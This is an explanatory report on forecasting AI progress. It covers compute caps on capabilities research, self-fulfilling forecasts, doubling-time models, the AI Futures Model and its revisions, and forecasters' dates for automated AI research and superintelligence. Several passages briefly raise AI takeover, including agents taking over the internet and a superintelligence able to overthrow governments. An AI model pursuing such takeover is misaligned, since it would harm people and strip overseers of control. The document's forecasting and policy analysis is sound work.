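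In their example of a disclosure, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to customers and 4% to other research. Capping capabilities research at 15% would cut its compute by a factor of more than four. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, as Cotra assumes, cutting experiment compute that much would by itself halve the speed of research. The cap would slow research further because the AI agents that write code and run experiments also use chips.

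The effect would fade as the company bought more chips. If its total compute grew 3.3-fold a year, 15% of the total would equal the original amount after about 15 months. This rough calculation ignores rising difficulty and better AI, which would also change the result, but it is close to Larsen and Dean's own rough estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over. Governments would have to use that time to agree on a longer-lasting measure.

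In another of the examples, the cap reduces capabilities research to 19% of compute, and the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%. If customers paid for all of that, the company could earn far more and buy more chips, so the investment loop would undo some of the slowdown. A cap set at a fixed amount of compute, rather than a fixed share, would avoid this but would be harder on companies that were growing quickly.

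Sorting the jobs will also be difficult. Research on making a model follow instructions, for example, can make it both safer and more capable. Larsen and Dean would count anything that improves capabilities, though they admit there are many edge cases. Amodei prefers to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. That targets the danger more directly, but it requires judging whether each model is safe enough, which auditors can do much less reliably than they can measure chip-hours. Lifland thinks such judgements will be contested because the science of assessing these risks is still poor.

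### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of AI progress can affect what it predicts. If investors believe a prediction of rapid progress, they may pay for more chips and so make it come true sooner. If a developer or government believes it, they may slow development, and the prediction may fail.

Suppose most people expect a milestone in 60 months, and a forecaster works out that if they go on expecting that, it will arrive in 36. Publishing this brings people's expectations forward by 24 months. If each of those months attracts enough money to bring the milestone forward by a quarter of a month, it arrives after 30 months, and the forecast was wrong because people believed it. To be right, the forecaster must publish a date, $F$, that already includes the reaction:

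$$F=36-\tfrac14(60-F)\quad\Rightarrow\quad F=28$$

If people responded with equally strong restraint, the minus sign would become a plus and the correct forecast would be about 41 months. The quarter is invented, and nobody has measured the real response. But the example shows that two forecasters who agree on everything about the technology could still differ by more than a year in their forecasts.

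The best-documented case of a forecast attracting investment comes from computer chips. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Chipmakers later based shared roadmaps on his prediction, listing the research needed to stay on schedule, and spent accordingly. In AI it is harder to tell whether forecasts attract investment, because the technical advances that justify optimistic forecasts also bring in revenue. Anthropic sold shares to the public in the same month that it told investors it might soon reach its doubling threshold, but those investors had many other reasons to buy. Forecasts do at least shape the debate over spending. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the speakers discuss whether Anthropic is buying too little compute for a company that expects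 such rapid progress.

Amodei's September essay is a clear case of a forecast leading to restraint. He predicted that agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months and gave this as a reason to slow down. Within three months, Anthropic had delayed a training run and restricted the use of its new models. The earlier OpenAI incident and Anthropic's worries about the security of its models also contributed. If the restraint spreads and no such attack occurs by September 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the warning was wrong or people acted on it in time.

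Restraint can also take effect sooner than new investment. A company can postpone a training run immediately, whereas new data centres take a year or more to build. Restraint could therefore affect a prediction about the next 12 months more than new investment could, while both could affect a prediction about 2030.

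## What the feedback loops do to timeline forecasts

A feedback loop can also make a forecast wrong when nobody reacts to it, because the loop changes how long each doubling takes. Kinniment and colleagues put AI's time horizon at 27 hours, with a doubling every 3.6 months. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings away, or about 22 months at a steady pace. If the first doubling takes $D$ months and each later one takes $q$ times as long as the one before, $n$ doublings take

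$$T=D\,\frac{1-q^{n}}{1-q}$$

In the table, $D$ is 3.6 months, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the same time, or 10% more.

| Task length | 10% less each time | Steady | 10% more each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 9 months | 9.5 months | 10 months |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 17 months | 22 months | 29 months |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 23 months | 34 months | 53 months |

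All three cases reach the work-month at nearly the same time, but their dates for ten work-years are two and a half years apart. If the doublings kept getting shorter, infinitely many would fit into 36 months.

Doublings could get longer if companies add chips and staff more slowly, or shorter if AI speeds up research or long tasks turn out to be easier than their length suggests. Cotra points out that few tasks inherently take a year, since most big software projects are bundles of jobs that take a few weeks each. If agents could do 80-hour tasks reliably and divide up the work themselves, they might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months.

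### Why past data fits all three curves

The three curves also differ little in the recent past. Run backwards from 27 hours, they give time horizons of 4.1, 2.7 and 1.4 hours a year ago, a spread about as large as the uncertainty in measuring a single model. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, METR's upper bound was 2.3 times its central estimate of about five hours. That estimate can't show which curve is right, because METR measured it on an older set of tasks.

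Errors that grow with task length are a bigger problem, because they would change the shape of the trend. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, would raise horizons by 28% to 47%.

The full history of the doubling time fits a sudden change around 2024 better than a feedback loop that steadily strengthened. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. It is now about 110 days. A steadily strengthening loop could explain the recent figures. If the doubling time had been 185 days in mid-2024 and each doubling had then taken 10% less time than the last, it would have reached 112 days by mid-2026, almost exactly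 what METR found. But the same curve implies a doubling time of about a year in 2019 and an average of 280 days over the following five years, much slower than the real trend. However, a loop that only became strong once coding agents arrived would look much the same as a sudden change.

### The AI Futures Model

To improve on extrapolating a trend, forecasters have to estimate how strong the feedback loops are. The most detailed attempt is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which simulates a leading AI company. Its main inputs are forecasts of how many chips and human researchers the company will have. In the model, the company's effective compute determines what share of coding tasks its AI can do and how good the AI's research taste is, meaning how well it chooses research directions, selects experiments and learns from the results.

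More coding help lets the company run more experiments, up to the limit set by its chips, and better research taste makes each experiment more valuable. The experiments improve the software, which raises effective compute, and the cycle starts again, though each improvement is harder to find than the last.

The model divides this process into three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, until the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to code. The AI Futures Project calls an AI at that level an Automated Coder. In the second, AI's research taste catches up with the best human researcher's, which produces a superhuman AI researcher and makes human researchers unnecessary. The third stage runs from there to superintelligence.

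The model still needs an assumption about how capable an AI must be to count as an Automated Coder. It originally used METR's time horizons for this, but nobody knows what horizon is long enough. The forecast also depends heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. With Daniel Kokotajlo's other settings from December 2025, full coding automation arrived in 2029 if doublings got faster and in 2034 if they didn't.

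In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two more anchors, revenue and coding uplift. The revenue method uses the observation that the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, and guesses what revenue an Automated Coder would bring in. Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. If $U_0$ is the uplift today, $U_{AC}$ the uplift from an Automated Coder and $D$ the time in which $U-1$ doubles, the simplest version of that method gives

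$$T=D\,\log_2\frac{U_{AC}-1}{U_0-1}$$

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Those estimates give a date of May 2028, 21 months after August 2026. The present uplift is the least certain of the three. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in the spring, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, 1.04, would put it in spring 2030.

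All three anchors gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. That reason is fairly weak, because the same people chose the parameters for all three and concede that they may have leaned towards their existing views. The rest of the model is also the same for all three.

The three forecasters who used the model in August disagreed by more than two years, as Lifland and colleagues reported:

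| Forecaster | 10% chance of an Automated Coder by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates include each person's adjustments for what the model leaves out, and they assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

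Changes in the assumed strength of the research loop have moved the group's dates more than new evidence has. Its first model, built for a scenario published in April 2025, put a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, in January 2027 at median settings. The December model put it in December 2031. Two of the five extra years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. The old model had assumed that an AI that doubled the speed of research would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency, ignoring that discoveries get harder. A bug also exaggerated how much AI helped along the way. Accounting for experiment compute, which the old model had ignored, added about another year, and slower growth in chips and staff added one more. Revised parameters, mostly for time horizons, accounted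 for the rest.

Another correction, in August, fixed a double-counting error. The model had treated today's pace of progress as what people would achieve without AI, so it counted AI's existing contribution twice. The error had little effect while AI contributed little, but it made the model's dates too early once AI was helping noticeably.

### A model with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, many of them guesses. Thomas Kwa spent about 15 hours on a simpler version with eight, published as METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Kwa objected that one parameter in the larger model, which sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. His model doesn't use time horizons.

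Let $f$ be the share of research tasks that AI can do, $L$ the number of human researchers, $C$ compute and $S$ software efficiency. Then

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha}C^{\zeta}S^{1-\beta}$$

The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ measure how much labour and compute help, and $\beta$ measures how quickly discoveries get harder. People do only the tasks AI can't do, so the equation divides $L$ by $1-f$. The share of tasks AI can do, $f$, rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. It approaches 100% without reaching it, whereas in the AI Futures Model AI eventually does all the coding.

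Timeline forecasts depend heavily on how steep that curve is. At one end of Kwa's range, going from 50% to 99% automation takes about 1,000 times as much effective compute, and at the other about 240 million times. Kwa estimates that effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year in early 2026. If growth stayed at that rate, the first increase would take 2.7 years and the second 7.5.

Kwa's median date for 99% automation is 2032. His model is deliberately cautious. It excludes full automation and allows doublings to shorten only through faster research. Even so, he thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people slow it down on purpose.

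The model has no separate term for research taste, so it omits the loop in which AI gets better at choosing experiments. For that reason, Kwa uses it only to predict when research will be automated. The AI Futures Model includes that loop, but both models take the supply of chips from a forecast made in advance, so neither includes the loop in which more capable AI brings in revenue that buys more chips. Even the version anchored to revenue uses it only as an indicator of how capable AI is. GATE, a model by Epoch AI, includes this investment loop.

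Neither model simulates how governments or the public respond. Lifland and Halstead adjust by hand for some of the models' other omissions. Lifland, for instance, expects faster progress after coding is automated because AI will also help design and make chips.

### The forecasts of November 2026

In November, METR's assessment of Anthropic led several forecasters to move their predicted dates earlier. Lifland and colleagues used it to calculate that the use of AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

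They responded with several simple extrapolations and a filtered version of the model. If AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent pace, it will match the best human researcher's in July or September 2027. Extending the trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated gives late 2027, and extending the trend in staff-reported uplift gives mid-2028. None of these extrapolations assumes that automation will speed progress up any further, so a date in 2027 is possible without a runaway loop if the recent pace lasts. However, some of that pace may come from a one-off gain in training methods.

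The filtered model keeps only the simulations in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In those simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May makes the date later, because the speed-up then grows more slowly than in most of the simulations that pass the first filter. Filtering is reasonable if the model has the right structure and only its parameters were off. But the model gave this outcome less than a 1 in 25 chance, which may mean that its structure is wrong, and Lifland and colleagues found no clear explanation for the miss. The speed-up is also uncertain, since METR could not publish most of the evidence behind its estimate of AI's share.

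Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar view for different reasons. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel had shortened that forecast, and *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) attributes the change mainly to AI's progress in mathematics. AI went from struggling with high-school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the field's most famous open questions, in 88 hours in 2026, though it showed little sign that it could ask deep new questions. Patel argues that AI research needs such questions even less than mathematics does, because companies care much more about which training method works than about why it works.

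The comparison leaves out a difference in cost. A computer can check a finished proof cheaply, whereas testing a training method at the frontier can take millions of dollars of computing. Patel's argument is therefore stronger for research questions that small experiments can settle.

Two other forecasts from that month help show the range. The head of the Alignment Research Center, interviewed by Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*, gave a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that dates should move earlier but thought some people were overreacting.

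| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition |
| Mowshowitz | superhuman AI researcher | somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Paul Christiano | superintelligence able to overthrow the government | one in three within a year, without any slowing down |
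| Dwarkesh Patel | AI equal to the best human AI researchers | within a couple of years |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI equal to the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | AI better than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | about 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | full automation | median 2040 |

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the forecasts are about different milestones. Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040 are dates for different events, and Kwa's 99% automation is not the same as a superhuman AI researcher. Kwa also published in February, before most of this year's evidence came out.

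The remaining differences between forecasts come from a few assumptions. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an explosion before 2029 above 50%. In the debate that Patel hosted, Erdil attributed their disagreement mainly to whether software can keep improving itself with fixed chips and data, which Erdil doubts. Patel's change of mind depends on the assumption that AI research consists mostly of well-defined problems. Mowshowitz disagrees with the AI Futures Project about how much METR's report should have changed people's minds, because he thinks the companies' own statements had already justified most of the update.

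### How earlier forecasts have done

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast with strong feedback loops. In its scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its writers thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median dates were later. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the co-authors on Astral Codex Ten, suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Somewhat slower progress would therefore be consistent with what they believed.

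Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's writers, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Combining the measures differently, by averaging over single predictions, would have given 75%. By August 2026 the estimate was 70% to 90%. The scenario's account of early 2026, with AI taking over much of the coding, held up well, but its prediction that China would pool its AI companies into a national project by mid-2026 did not.

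How accurate the scenario looks now depends on the measure. If METR's assessment is right, AI was speeding up progress in November as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. But the scenario is far too optimistic about the length of real tasks that AI can do. Naam compared its task lengths at an 80% success rate with internal figures from OpenAI and Google, and the scenario's were 111 and 114 times as long.

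Forecasts for 2026 mostly erred in the other direction. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that the trend would slow within a year or two, because companies could not keep increasing reinforcement learning so quickly. It hadn't slowed by November. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and decided that a one-year horizon at 80% reliability would be enough, rather than a three-year one. At four months per doubling, the second change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months. By August his median was November 2027, about two years earlier than it had been less than eight months before.

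Cotra's correction may have gone too far. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and in March Cotra replaced it with a guess of over 100 hours. METR's November figure is much closer to 24 hours, though it comes from different tasks.

Forecasters had made the opposite error the year before. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but the best model at that point managed a little over two. Longer-range forecasts have tended to be too late. The AI Futures Project notes that a model by Tom Davidson originally gave 2040 for AI that matches people at nearly everything, but gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with updated figures for compute and algorithms.

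One forecast of acceleration itself has not yet been resolved. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to ask eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) how likely effective compute was to grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

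Any such two-year period must begin by the end of 2026, so progress would have to average three times its old pace across 2027 and 2028. At twice its recent pace, Anthropic alone may or may not be near that level, because the survey's baseline is an earlier period when progress was probably slower. METR calls the survey a pilot and its results only suggestive. On several questions, some participants' answers differed by factors of many thousands.

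### Two dates in one forecast

Forecasts often combine when AI will automate research with how fast progress will go afterwards. Suppose two people both give a 32% chance of an intelligence explosion by the end of 2028. One thinks research has an 80% chance of being automated by then, and that automation would lead to an explosion in only 40% of cases. The other gives automation a 40% chance and thinks an explosion would follow in 80% of cases. If a company automates its research in 2027, the first person should raise their estimate of an explosion to 40% and the second to 80%.

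In the AI Futures Model, the pace of progress after full automation varies widely between simulations. With Lifland's settings in December 2025, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took 20% longer than the last in the median case, if only research taste improved. The doublings got shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% each took at most 70% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a month, five doublings take 7.4 months in the median case and 2.8 months or less in the fastest 17%. These figures leave out new chips, which would shorten both times.

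Lifland himself then put the chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence at 30% in under a year and 60% in under three. In August the group accounted for the time it takes to train each new model, which made very fast transitions less likely in its forecast. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* describes another possible delay, since even millions of automated researchers can divide up only some of the work and must do the rest in sequence.

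In the AI Futures Model, simulations that reach a superhuman coder early also tend to progress faster afterwards, because the same parameters strengthen automation before and after that point. Among simulations with a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% had doublings that shortened about as fast as in the fastest 17% of all runs. The November filter therefore probably selects simulations that are fast both before and after the superhuman coder. Kokotajlo isn't sure the link is real. He points out that if automation came later, companies would have far more chips, and progress afterwards could be faster.

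Evidence about the first date is also only limited evidence about the second. As Davidson argued, METR's assessment is stronger evidence that automation is near than that progress will then keep accelerating. The 2025 survey tested this distinction with hypothetical results. If AI beat human researchers at month-long open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median probability of a threefold acceleration rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' rose only from 20% to 20.5%. If a panel of experts instead agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts thought the acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.
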